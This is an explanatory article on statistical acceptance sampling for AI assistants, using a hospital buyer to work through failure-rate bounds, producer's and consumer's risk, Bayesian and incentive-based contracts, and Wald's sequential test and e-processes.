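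The harm from rejecting a good assistant depends on how many other good ones are available. If the hospital could choose among many assistants, all at the acceptable rate, it would test 1.8 of them on average to find one that passed. That would take about 200 trials in total, which is still fewer than one long test needs. If only one assistant on the market can read the hospital's records, saving four days of a nurse's work doesn't justify a test that rejects a good assistant nearly half the time.

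The short test is sometimes stricter for models between the two rates. It accepts an assistant with a 1% failure rate about 32% of the time, compared with 68% for the longer test, and some buyers may prefer that. But it also rejects nearly all other models more often, including good ones. At a 3% failure rate, where the hospital most wants a rejection, the short test is five times as likely as the longer one to accept.

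It also rejects a model for a single failure, even though one failure can be evidence in the model's favor. In 114 trials, exactly one failure has a probability of 32% at the acceptable rate and 23% at the rejectable rate, so this result is 1.4 times as likely at the acceptable rate. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks. Exactly one harmful response in 520 prompts is about seven times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because about five harmful responses would be expected at 1%.

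This reasoning applies to failures of ordinary severity, and the hospital may still reject an assistant for a single critical one.

### The rule of three and the exact bound

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is very nearly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the bound is about 1%.

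Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, its origin is unknown, but it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The rule is slightly cautious, overstating the exact bound by about 5% at 30 trials and by 16% at ten. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a more general formula for confidence levels other than 95%. At 90% confidence, the three becomes 2.3.

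The result is an upper limit, and people can mistake it for an estimate. Regulators tell drug companies to use the rule of three when assigning a frequency to a reaction seen only after a drug went on sale, which can make the reaction look more common on the label than it is. If 3,000 trial patients had no such reaction, the limit is one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. The hospital could make the same mistake by announcing, after 114 clean trials, that its assistant fails on 2.6% of messages.

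The number of clean trials grows quickly as the rate to exclude gets smaller:

| Failure rate to exclude | Failures in a million answers | Clean trials for 90% confidence | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 460 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 23,025 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 10 | 230,258 | 299,572 |

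Kaur uses the same calculation to argue that safety benchmarks are more informative about common failures than their critics admit. Excluding a 1% harm rate takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and AdvBench has 520 prompts. The conclusion covers only prompts like AdvBench's. A hospital whose nurses can judge a few thousand answers can rule out a failure rate above about one in 1,000 if every answer passes. Showing that a critical failure happens less than once in 100,000 answers would take almost 300,000 judgments, again with no failures.

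When some trials fail, the rule of three no longer applies. The buyer can calculate the upper bound as the billing company did for its four failures in 400 trials, with beta in place of 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. Published intervals usually have two ends, with half the permitted error at each. A buyer who only cares whether the rate is too high can put all the error at the upper end.

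The bound and the sampling plan give the same decision. With five failures in 462 trials, the 90% upper bound is 1.998%, just below the hospital's limit of 2%. With six, it is 2.27%. The hospital can therefore state its rule as either "at most five failures" or "a 90% upper bound no higher than 2%". If it uses the second version, the board can also see how close the result was.

Klie and colleagues strongly discourage the interval that many textbooks teach first, which treats the observed rate as normally distributed. It works badly for failure rates near zero, which are the rates a buyer hopes to see. After 114 clean trials it gives an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero, as if the test had proved that the assistant never fails. In the 462-trial test it puts the 90% upper bound for six failures at 1.97%, so a hospital that relied on it would accept the assistant with six failures.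 The consumer's risk would then be 18% instead of 10%. Exact bounds err slightly in the other direction and require a few more trials than necessary, but Klie and colleagues prefer that error.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality asks for 500 times as many trials

Some calculations of test size start instead from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. It says that if n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of its true value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For a test without failures, the observed rate is zero and the shortfall is p itself. Requiring e^(−2np²) to be at most 5% gives

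n ≥ ln(20) / (2p²).

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million clean trials to exclude a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, while the exact calculation requires 2,995. Either number is enough to exclude the rate. A model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, but Hoeffding's inequality only shows that this chance is at most 99.4%.

The inequality is so loose here because it has to hold for every kind of score between 0 and 1, including scores that vary as much as possible. Pass/fail results with a 0.1% failure rate have a variance of about 0.001, while the largest possible variance is 0.25. As a result, the exact number of trials grows in proportion to 1/p, while Hoeffding's number grows in proportion to 1/p². Hoeffding's number is about 25 times the exact number at the hospital's rejectable rate, 500 times at 0.1% and 50,000 times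 at one in 100,000.

Hoeffding's inequality is useful when a judge gives graded scores, because the binomial formula doesn't apply to them. There is no reason to use this loose version for pass-or-fail trials. A sharper version reduces to (1 − p)^n when a test has no failures, which matches the exact answer. A buyer who used the loose version could easily conclude that no affordable test can exclude a 0.1% failure rate, when a few weeks of judging would be enough.

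### A European rule with two points on the curve

The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014) already contains a rule of this type for measuring instruments such as electricity meters and taximeters. A manufacturer can have every instrument tested or let an independent body test a random sample from each lot. For the sample, the directive sets two points on the operating characteristic curve: a 95% probability of acceptance, with "a non-conformity of less than 1 %", and a 5% probability of acceptance, with a non-conformity of less than 7%.

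The second point limits the consumer's risk. The words "less than" make it unclear whether the first protects the manufacturer. WELMEC, the association of European authorities for legal metrology, took the wording to mean that the fault rate at which lots pass 95% of the time must be below 1%. On that reading, a lot with exactly 1% faulty instruments must pass less than 95% of the time, so the producer's risk at 1% must be more than 5% and can be far higher.

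Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, worked out the smallest plans that this reading permits for large lots. A plan that tests 42 instruments and allows no faults meets the rule, but it rejects 34% of lots in which 1% of instruments are faulty. Allowing one faulty instrument in 66 reduces this to 14%, and allowing two in 88 to 6%. One plan in official use at the time, which tested 50 instruments and allowed no faults, rejected almost 40% of such lots.

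Müller did see a use for the short tests. A manufacturer who knows that its instruments are practically perfect loses little by choosing one, and a manufacturer whose goods are cheap to make but expensive to inspect may accept a high risk of rejection. The directive let manufacturers weigh these costs themselves, whereas a hospital that picks a zero-failure test for an AI model makes that choice for the seller.

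In *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021), Klauenberg, Müller and Elster proposed reading the two points as upper limits on both risks. A lot with 1% or fewer faulty instruments should pass at least 95% of the time, and one with 7% or more should pass at most 5% of the time. For very large lots, the smallest plan that meets both limits tests 109 instruments and allows three faults, with a producer's risk of 2.4% and a consumer's risk of 4.9%.

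One reason for the change was fairness to manufacturers. Another was that the old reading could prohibit a test that makes no mistakes. Suppose one instrument in a lot of 100 is faulty. If an inspector tests all 100 and allows one fault, the lot is certain to pass, as it should, because the inspection has shown that exactly 1% are faulty. But the old reading required such a lot to pass less than 95% of the time. With upper limits on both risks, full inspection is always permitted.

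This requires a sample 2.6 times as large as that of the smallest zero-failure plan. Klauenberg and colleagues argue that manufacturers should save more from having fewer good lots rejected than they spend on the larger sample, though they did not calculate the costs. WELMEC (2023) adopted the new reading in a revised version of its guide, and its committee approved the revision in May 2024 (Klenovsky, 2024, *Resolutions of Session B of the 5th WELMEC e.V Committee Meeting*). The guide is only advisory, and the directive kept its old wording. Bavaria's weights and measures office now recommends the new plans to manufacturers, and its leaflet *Merkblatt M-50* (Bayerisches Landesamt für Maß und Gewicht, 2025) explains why the samples have grown.

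A buyer of AI can avoid the same thirteen years of confusion by writing "at least" and "at most" into the contract. The hospital's clause could say that the test must have at least a 95% probability of accepting the model if its failure rate is 0.5% or less, and at most a 10% probability if its failure rate is 2% or more. Anyone can then use a spreadsheet to check whether a proposed plan complies.

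### Why the volume of use hardly matters

The acceptance probability depends on n, c and p, but not on how many messages the model will eventually answer. The billing company's 400 trials were therefore as informative for ten million customers as for ten thousand.

For a finite population, the binomial distribution is an approximation, because each draw slightly changes the share of bad answers among the remaining messages. Suppose 20,000 of the hospital's million messages would produce bad answers. After 462 draws without a failure, that share would have risen from 2% to 2.0009%. The hypergeometric distribution, which is exact for drawing without replacement, gives practically the same plan.

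The difference matters only when the sample is a large part of the whole, and then it usually helps the buyer. Müller calculated zero-failure plans for the directive's 7% limit at every lot size. A lot of 16 instruments needs a sample of 15, a lot of 100 needs 34, and every lot above 3,063 needs 42. Small lots need fewer trials because each good instrument the inspector removes noticeably raises the share of faulty ones among those left.

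Officials had overlooked this. For lots of 150,001 to 500,000 instruments, they used a plan from the ISO tables that tested 800 and allowed ten faults, although testing 88 and allowing two would have satisfied the directive as the authorities then read it. The larger test distinguishes good lots from bad ones better, and a factory may want that for its own quality control. But Müller objected that the directive's two points gave no reason for the sample to keep growing with the lot. The Bayerisches Landesamt für Maß und Gewicht now recommends the 109-instrument plan for every lot of 1,500 or more.

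The volume of use matters when the hospital chooses its rates. If the service grew from one million messages a year to ten million and the board still wanted to reject any assistant that would give 20,000 bad answers a year, the rejectable rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.2%. If the acceptable rate also fell tenfold, the plan would still allow five failures but would need about 4,600 trials.

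## Dividing the risk of error between buyer and seller

The hospital's plan, which tests 462 messages and allows at most five failures, has a 3.0% chance of rejecting an assistant that fails at the acceptable rate and a 10.0% chance of accepting one that fails at the rejectable rate. If the hospital still tests 462 messages but changes the number of failures it allows, it lowers one of these risks and raises the other.

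| Failures allowed in 462 trials | Producer's risk (at 0.5%) | Consumer's risk (at 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 18.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 29.4% |

Allowing one more failure makes both good and bad models more likely to pass. Lowering both risks takes more trials or a wider gap between p0 and p1. With 924 trials and nine failures allowed, the producer's risk falls to 2.0% and the consumer's risk to 1.1%.

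Widening the gap between the acceptable and rejectable failure rates requires no extra trials. If the board moved the rejectable rate to 3% and allowed six failures in 462 trials, the seller's risk would be 0.9% and the buyer's 1.4%. But the board would have to accept that an assistant that fails 2% of the time would then pass the test 18% of the time.

### What each error costs

The hospital's limits of 5% and 10% are round numbers, not yet connected to the harm each error would do. Decision theory provides a way to connect them. For now, "bad" means a failure rate of exactly 2% and "good" means exactly 0.5%. Let L be the harm from accepting a bad model divided by the harm from rejecting a good one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is bad.

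The test result enters through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result for a bad model divided by its probability for a good one. Multiplying O by the likelihood ratio gives the odds that the model is bad after the test. Accepting has the lower expected cost when those odds, multiplied by L, are at most 1. The hospital should therefore accept when

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O).

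For k failures in 462 trials, the likelihood ratio is

(0.02 / 0.005)^k × (0.98 / 0.995)^(462 − k).

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 4, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.985. The result is 0.015 for two failures, 0.060 for three, 0.24 for four, 0.99 for five and 4.0 for six.

Suppose the board thinks that one in five assistants on the market is bad, so O is 0.25, and that accepting a bad one would do 20 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The limit is then 1/(20 × 0.25), or 0.2, and the hospital should accept an assistant with three failures and reject one with four. An assistant with four failures is still 94% likely to be good, but the hospital should reject it because the 6% chance that it is bad, weighted by 20, is 1.2, which is more than 0.94.

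A board can also run the same calculation in reverse to find what ratio of harms would justify a given test. With these prior odds, allowing five failures in 462 is the right choice only if accepting a bad assistant does between one and four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A board that sets error risks of 5% and 10% out of habit has in effect chosen a ratio in that range, which looks low for a medical assistant.

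Kaur derives the same rule for regulators. If an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are even, the limit is 0.01. When the good rate is half the bad rate, reaching that limit takes 915 trials without a failure if the bad rate is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. The hospital would need only 304, because its bad rate is higher and further from its good rate.

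### Bayesian plans and utility

A real assistant could have any failure rate, so a fuller calculation starts from a prior distribution, which represents how plausible the buyer finds each rate before the test. In *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions*, Uhlig, Colson and colleagues (2025) propose such plans as an alternative to those in ISO 2859 and its companion for measured quantities, ISO 3951. They say the method also suits AI classifiers, with each classification treated as one item.

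Their plans weigh benefits against costs instead of limiting two risks. Let B be the benefit of one item, D the damage from one bad item, and T the cost of testing one. If the buyer accepts a lot of N items, of which M are bad, after testing n, its utility is

N × B − M × D − n × T.

If the buyer rejects the lot, it has spent only n × T. Accepting is therefore worthwhile when the expected failure rate, given the test result, is at most B/D. The buyer picks the sample size and number of allowed failures that give the highest average utility over the prior.

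If the hospital judges that a bad answer does 100 times as much damage as an answer does good, its break-even failure rate is 1%. Under the prior that Uhlig and colleagues recommend when there are no earlier results, the expected failure rate after y failures in n trials is (y + 0.5)/(n + 1). For 462 trials, this stays below 1% with up to four failures, one fewer than the hospital's plan allows.

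Testing costs can make the sample much smaller. In one example from Uhlig and colleagues, with 100,000 items, damage of 10B, a testing cost of 5B and a prior averaging 10% bad items, the best plan tests 175 items and allows 17 failures. They recommend testing only 27 items and allowing two failures, because utility is so flat near its peak that the smaller plan loses at most a tenth of it. Testing costs matter less to a hospital with a million messages a year, since a few hundred extra judgments cost little compared with what is at stake.

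Sometimes the best plan is not to test. For 1,000 packages of meat with damage of 100B and a testing cost of 5B, customs officers should reject the lot uninspected unless the supplier has had at least 50 recent packages pass without a failure. In other cases, the best plan in the tables is to accept without testing.

### When a good record belongs to another model

A seller will want the buyer to count its past results. Suppose that its previous assistant failed on two of 1,000 hospital messages. If the hospital adds those trials at full weight to its 462 new ones, the expected failure rate after y new failures is (y + 2.5)/1,463, which stays below 1% for up to 12 new failures. A model at the rejectable rate would fail only about nine times on average, so including the earlier results would leave the test with little power to reject it.

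Successive lots from a factory usually come from the same machines, so the last lot is a fair guide to the next. A new AI model may come from a new training run, and its name may not show this. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that four of six providers document general model names that they redirect to newer models over time, so a good record under such a name may belong to several different models.

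Uhlig and colleagues accept part of this objection. In their example, a very favorable prior is followed by 10 failures in 20 trials, yet a simple Bayesian calculation still gives an estimated failure rate of 5%. They therefore give the record only 80% of the initial weight and a noncommittal prior the other 20%. If the new results clash with the record, weight shifts toward the noncommittal prior. In the example, nearly all of it shifts, and the estimate rises to about 50%. For the hospital, the same correction lowers the limit from 12 failures to six. Uhlig and colleagues also count only tests from the previous two or three months.

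This answers the objection when the test is long enough to contradict the record, but a buyer that accepts without testing has no test results that could contradict it. The hospital would do better to count earlier trials only if they used the same version of the assistant and the same rules for what counts as a failure. Results from older models can still help it decide which assistants to test.

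### Whose prior counts

The seller and the hospital will often disagree about O. Suppose the seller estimates that one in 50 models like its own is bad, while the hospital estimates one in two. If both agree that L is 20, the test allows five failures in 462 trials under the seller's odds and two under the hospital's. The seller knows more about its model, but it also gains from sounding confident.

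Uhlig and colleagues use the buyer's prior. They say the method should eventually include both parties' views, and cite theory that Dennis Lindley and Nozer Singpurwalla developed in the early 1990s. The buyer's prior is the natural choice for the buyer's own decision, because the buyer bears the consequences of using the model. But it is a poor contract term, because the seller can't check whether the buyer is really as pessimistic as it claims. The buyer can use its prior and its costs to choose a plan, then put only the number of trials and allowed failures in the contract. The seller can calculate both parties' risks from those two numbers without agreeing to anyone's prior.

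### Ten requirements instead of one

The hospital will probably want to test several things separately, such as medical errors, privacy and usefulness. Suppose it sets ten requirements and tests each on its own sample, with a producer's risk of 3%. A model at the acceptable rate on every requirement passes all ten tests with probability 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the hospital has about a 26% chance of rejecting it even though it meets every requirement.

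The extra tests don't weaken the hospital's protection. A model at the rejectable rate on privacy still has to pass the privacy test, so it gets through at most 10% of the time, however many other tests there are. Buyers can therefore add requirements without noticing that each one raises the seller's risk of having a good model rejected.

Lowering the producer's risk of each test to about 0.35% is a better remedy than letting a model fail one of the ten tests. If one failed test were allowed, a model at the rejectable rate on one requirement and the acceptable rate on the other nine would pass about 78% of the time. With the hospital's two rates, the lower risk takes 708 trials per requirement, about 50% more than before, with up to nine failures allowed. The total producer's risk is then 3.4%.

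The hospital can save queries by scoring the same messages against all ten requirements. The results are no longer independent, but the total producer's risk still can't exceed the sum of the ten separate risks, which is 3.5% here.

### Trying again after a failure

A rejected seller can submit the same model again. If the consumer's risk is 10% and each test uses fresh messages, a model at the rejectable rate has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of passing at least one of five tests. The hospital has the same chance of buying a bad assistant if it tests five from different sellers, all at the rejectable rate, and buys the first that passes.

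The simplest remedy is to refuse a second test unless the seller has changed the model. But the buyer of a hosted model can't tell whether it has changed, and *Auditing a Moving Target* found no provider contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. The hospital would have to write its own clause requiring the seller to name a fixed version and describe any changes.

If the model has not changed, throwing away the first result wastes evidence. The hospital can instead add a second sample of 462 to the first and accept if the 924 trials contain at most nine failures. This second chance adds at most 1.1 percentage points to the consumer's risk, whereas a fresh test would add nine points. It also lowers the seller's risk of having a good model finally rejected from 3.0% to 2.0% or less.

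When the model has changed, the old results no longer count, and the hospital needs to decide how much consumer's risk it will tolerate over all attempts and divide that among them. For a total of 10% over five attempts, each test can have a risk of 2%, which means allowing three failures in 462. If every version stays at the rejectable rate, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 8.3%. A good model fails any one of these tests 20% of the time but fails all five only about 0.03% of the time. If the hospital instead halves the risk at each attempt (5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on), the total never exceeds 10%, however many times the seller resubmits.

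*Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (Michaillat and McCloskey) applies similar reasoning to researchers who keep analyzing data until something looks significant. It makes the threshold stricter from the start, so that significant results occur at the intended rate after researchers respond to it.

All of this requires fresh messages, though the pooled test needs them only for its second sample. If the assistant runs on the seller's servers, the seller receives every message in the first test and could tune the assistant to them. The hospital should keep a reserve of unused messages and tell a rejected seller which rules its assistant broke, but not on which messages. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, which would also mean that each hospital doesn't have to build its own reserve.

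### Making a bad model unprofitable to submit

A testing fee can discourage sellers of bad assistants from applying at all, whereas limits on resubmission affect only those who have already applied. Suppose the contract would bring the seller a profit of $1 million. A seller who knows that its assistant is at the rejectable rate has a 10% chance of passing, so each attempt is worth $100,000 on average. If a test costs more than that, the seller loses money on average with every attempt, however many it makes. The seller of a good assistant passes 97% of the time, so it still expects to make about $870,000 after paying the fee. If the hospital returned the fee to sellers who pass, the fee would have to be a little over $111,000 to have the same effect.

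Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff turned this reasoning into a general theory, principal-agent hypothesis testing. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) describes a regulator who first announces a cost C and a list of reward rules. An applicant, who knows its own quality, may then pay C, choose a rule, run the trial and collect the reward that rule assigns to the result. The regulator wants rules under which no bad applicant can expect to profit.

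Bates and colleagues showed that a rule has this property exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 for every bad applicant. The reward can then grow with the evidence instead of being all or nothing.

Chugg and colleagues extend the theory to applicants who watch the results come in and stop whenever they choose. In one version, the buyer promises a payment each time the evidence reaches a new level. A bad applicant's chance of ever reaching level a is at most 1/a, so a payment r at that level costs the buyer at most r/a on average. The sum of r/a over all levels must not exceed the entry cost.

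For a $10,000 fee, the hospital could offer the seller a pilot contract worth $100,000 to the seller if the evidence reaches level 20, and an extension worth $500,000 if it reaches level 100. Each uses up $5,000 of the fee. Suppose the hospital measures evidence by how many times more probable the results are at a 0.5% failure rate than at a 2% rate. Two failures in 462 trials would then give 68, which would earn the pilot, and one failure would give 275, which would earn both.

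Very strict tests may also deter good sellers, a loss the buyer never sees. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count these absent sellers as errors too. In their model, sellers know how good their products are and decide whether to apply and how large a trial to run. At a critical level of consumer's risk, the seller of a borderline product just breaks even by applying. Below that level, no one with a bad product applies, so making the test stricter prevents no bad approvals and only keeps good products away.

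They used public figures on costs and revenues to estimate this critical risk for drugs. The 5% threshold that American regulators commonly use fits drugs with roughly median revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the critical risk is between 10% and 20%, so the usual threshold may keep out effective drugs with modest sales. By the same reasoning, if applying costs an AI seller $50,000 and the contract is worth $1 million, lowering the consumer's risk below 5% deters no additional sellers.

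The hospital shouldn't relax its test on this argument alone. In the model, sellers know their failure rates, but a real seller that sincerely overrates its assistant will pay the fee and apply. Only the test protects the hospital from that seller. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the theory to applicants who consider risk as well as average profit. A cautious seller with a good assistant may decide not to apply even when applying would be profitable on average.

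### Getting the seller to reveal what it knows

A contract can also reveal some of the seller's private knowledge. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) constructs menus of tests and payoffs from which sellers with different priors choose differently. The buyer learns the seller's prior from this choice and can then test as well as if it had known the prior all along. This partly settles whose prior to use, since the seller has to back its claim with money.

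Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a developer who must state how good its product is before the test. Rewarding the developer according to the likelihood ratio for its claim encourages exaggeration. On the hospital's 462 trials, a seller whose true failure rate is 0.5% would raise its expected reward almost sixfold by claiming a rate of zero. It would usually get nothing, but a test with no failures would pay a very large reward. Ramdas constructs reward rules, mainly for measured quantities, under which developers do best by telling the truth, bad developers gain nothing by entering, and every good one expects a profit. The rules assume that developers care only about average profit and that the buyer can verify the experiment. They don't work if a seller can secretly route test messages to a better model.

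The buyer can also make the thresholds for later tests depend on earlier results. *Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols* gives a two-period example in which such thresholds encourage applicants to put in more effort and be more selective about what they submit.

Once the contract is signed, the seller has an incentive to serve a cheaper model, because doing so saves money on every request. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that paying for each success may not prevent this. On the coding benchmark it uses, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. If the buyer leaves after its first success, the seller collects one payment either way and earns more by serving the cheaper model.

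One proposed contract pays the provider a fixed sum at the end unless the results favor a cheaper model over the promised one by more than a set factor. If that factor is 1/alpha, a provider that served the promised model loses its payment with probability at most alpha, no matter when the buyer leaves. A smaller alpha gives the provider more protection, but the buyer must then promise a larger sum to keep the provider honest.

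## Using fewer queries: sequential and adaptive tests

The hospital's plan requires 462 judged answers, regardless of the early results. If the first 300 contain no failures, or the first 60 contain five, the nurses judging them will reasonably want to stop. Stopping early can cut the average length of the test by about half, but only if the stopping rule accounts for each time the results are checked.

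### Why stopping when the results look good fails

Suppose the hospital's team recalculates the ordinary 90% upper bound after every answer and accepts the assistant the first time the bound falls below 2%. That happens after 114 answers if none has failed, after 194 if one has, and so on up to 462 answers with five failures. If the team fixed any one of these sample sizes in advance, an assistant that fails 2% of the time would have at most a 10% chance of passing. But checking after every answer gives it six chances to pass, which raises the overall probability to 23%.

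With no upper limit on the number of trials, the error rate keeps growing. Many tests report a p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that an experimenter who stops the first time the p-value drops below a fixed threshold can get a false positive 100% of the time, given enough data. The error rate is also high at realistic sample sizes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which nothing had any effect and checked an ordinary 5% test continuously. By 2,500 respondents, the test had found a nonexistent effect in about 35% of the surveys.

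### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that looks at the results after every trial and still controls both risks. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the rejectable and acceptable rates. After n trials with k failures, the total is

L = k × ln(p1/p0) + (n − k) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

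For the hospital, each failure adds 1.386 to the total and each pass subtracts 0.0152. The test has two boundaries:

- Reject when L reaches ln((1 − beta)/alpha), which is ln(18), or 2.89.
- Accept when L falls to ln(beta/(1 − alpha)), which is ln(0.105), or −2.25.

If the result falls between the boundaries, the hospital judges another answer. The boundaries limit the risks because any sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 18 times as probable at the rejectable rate as at the acceptable rate. The test rejects at most 100% of assistants at the rejectable rate, so it rejects at most 1/18, or 5.6%, of those at the acceptable rate. By the same reasoning, the consumer's risk is at most 10.5%.

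These limits are slightly above the 5% and 10% that the hospital asked for. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a paper from the US Census Bureau, also says that Wald's test meets its specifications approximately. The actual risks in the hospital's test, found by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in acceptance, are 3.2% for the producer and 10.1% for the consumer. The producer's risk is well below its limit because the failure that triggers a rejection usually takes the total some way past the boundary.

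The hospital can work out the whole test in advance and give the judges a table:

| Failures so far | Accept on reaching this trial | Reject if the latest failure came by this trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | – |
| 1 | 241 | – |
| 2 | 333 | – |
| 3 | 425 | 86 |
| 4 | 518 | 178 |
| 5 | 610 | 271 |

An assistant with no failures passes after 149 trials, and each failure adds about 91 successful trials to that requirement. The test never rejects an assistant for only two failures, but it does reject one whose third failure comes within the first 86 trials.

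Wald's formula estimates the average number of trials by dividing the expected final total by the average change per trial. It gives 244 trials at the acceptable rate and 185 at the rejectable rate. The formula ignores the overshoot at the boundaries, and an exact calculation gives about 255 and 220, which are 45% and 52% below the fixed plan's 462. For an assistant at the acceptable rate, that cuts the nurse's work from 38.5 hours to about 21 on average.

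No other test with the same two risks has a shorter average length at either the acceptable or the rejectable failure rate. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to AI agents, cites this result as the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem. The theorem doesn't cover failure rates between the two, where the total has no clear trend toward either boundary. For an assistant that fails 1% of the time, the hospital's test takes about 360 trials on average, and 24% of tests are still undecided after 462. Even at the acceptable and rejectable rates, about 9% of tests run longer than the fixed plan.

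Klie and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated checks of labeled text, with an acceptable error rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 3%. On a dataset with 6.4% errors, the sequential test needed 92 checks on average and the fixed plan 585. On a dataset with 2.0% errors, halfway between the two rates, the figures were 627 and 682.

Some published comparisons overstate the savings. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that distinguishing a success rate of 85% from one of 95% takes roughly 58 sessions with Wald's test and 184 with a fixed sample. The figure of 184 comes from the loose version of Hoeffding's inequality. A fixed plan that runs 95 sessions and accepts the model if at most eight fail keeps both risks below 5%, so Wald's test saves about 40% of the sessions rather than about 70%.

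The hospital will probably want to cap the number of trials so that it can budget for the test. Klie and colleagues suggest stopping at the fixed plan's sample size and applying its limit on failures, which they say preserves the guarantees. They also recommend adjusting the two boundaries, which the hospital would need to do. If it kept Wald's boundaries, stopped at 462 trials and accepted with up to five failures, the consumer's risk would rise from 10.1% to 13.5%, because a bad assistant could pass either early or at the end. Klie and colleagues also mention a cap of three times the fixed plan's size, which here would be 1,386 trials. Even an assistant with a 1% failure rate would reach that cap only about one time in a hundred.

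### Double sampling

Factories have long used a simpler scheme called double sampling. The inspector accepts or rejects after a first sample if the result is clear, and otherwise draws a second. For example, the hospital could judge 250 answers, accept if at most one fails and reject if six or more do. With two to five failures, it would judge another 250 and accept if the two samples had at most five failures in total. The producer's risk would be 3.8% and the consumer's risk 8.6%. The hospital would judge about 338 answers on average at the acceptable rate and 394 at the rejectable rate, and never more than 500.

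ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) gives the largest possible savings for very good lots as 37% with double sampling and 85% with sequential sampling. A hospital whose assistant never failed would save 68% of its queries with Wald's test. But ISO warns that inspectors misunderstand sequential rules more easily, that managers can't schedule work of unknown length, and that testing items one at a time is slow when each test takes a long time. It recommends sequential plans only where inspecting an item is expensive compared with the overheads.

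Part of this problem does not arise with AI models. An assistant can answer a thousand messages in an hour, so the hospital can collect all the answers at once, put them in random order and pay nurses to judge only as many as the test needs. The hospital can also check the results against the boundaries after every 20 judged answers, which makes the test slightly longer but easier to organize.

ISO also forbids inspectors to switch between types of plan during an inspection, because a choice that depends on the results can drastically change the risks. RAC, a reliability center of the US Defense Department, gives an example of double sampling in which inspectors test 20 devices, accept if at least 16 survive, reject if 13 or fewer do, and otherwise test 20 more. The plan accepts 98% of devices with the desired reliability of 90%, but it also accepts about two-thirds of devices with 80% reliability,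 which RAC calls unacceptable. RAC offers the plan only as an illustration, and a buyer should calculate both risks before copying it.

### Betting against a bad model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that Wald's guarantees, which apply when a team stops at his boundaries, don't protect a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. Such a team needs a measure of evidence that remains valid whenever it stops, such as an e-process.

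*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains e-processes through a betting game. A player starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that give no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. If the player's money grows a lot anyway, the hypothesis is probably false.

The hospital tests the hypothesis that the assistant fails at least 2% of the time. One suitable bet multiplies the player's money by 1.0153 after each pass and divides it by four after each failure. At a failure rate of exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25, which is 1. At higher rates it is below 1, so the player can't expect to profit if the assistant is one the hospital wants to reject.

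Ville's inequality, which also underlies the staged payments to sellers, limits a bad assistant's chance of ever turning $1 into $a to at most 1/a. If the hospital accepts when the money reaches $10, the consumer's risk is at most 10%, however often anyone checks the results. An assistant that never fails reaches $10 after 152 trials, only three more than in Wald's test. The hospital can decide rejections in the same way, using a second bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 0.5%. Rejecting when this bet reaches $20 keeps the producer's risk at or below 5%.

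The two tests are so similar because the player's money is the reciprocal of Wald's likelihood ratio. The e-process takes three more trials, but it lets the hospital stop early and resume later. Suppose the hospital's budget runs out after 100 answers, one of which failed. Wald's test has not reached a boundary, so it gives no verdict. The e-process stands at $1.12, which is almost no evidence against the assistant being bad, and the hospital can report that figure honestly. If it gets more funding next month, it can continue from $1.12 with new messages.

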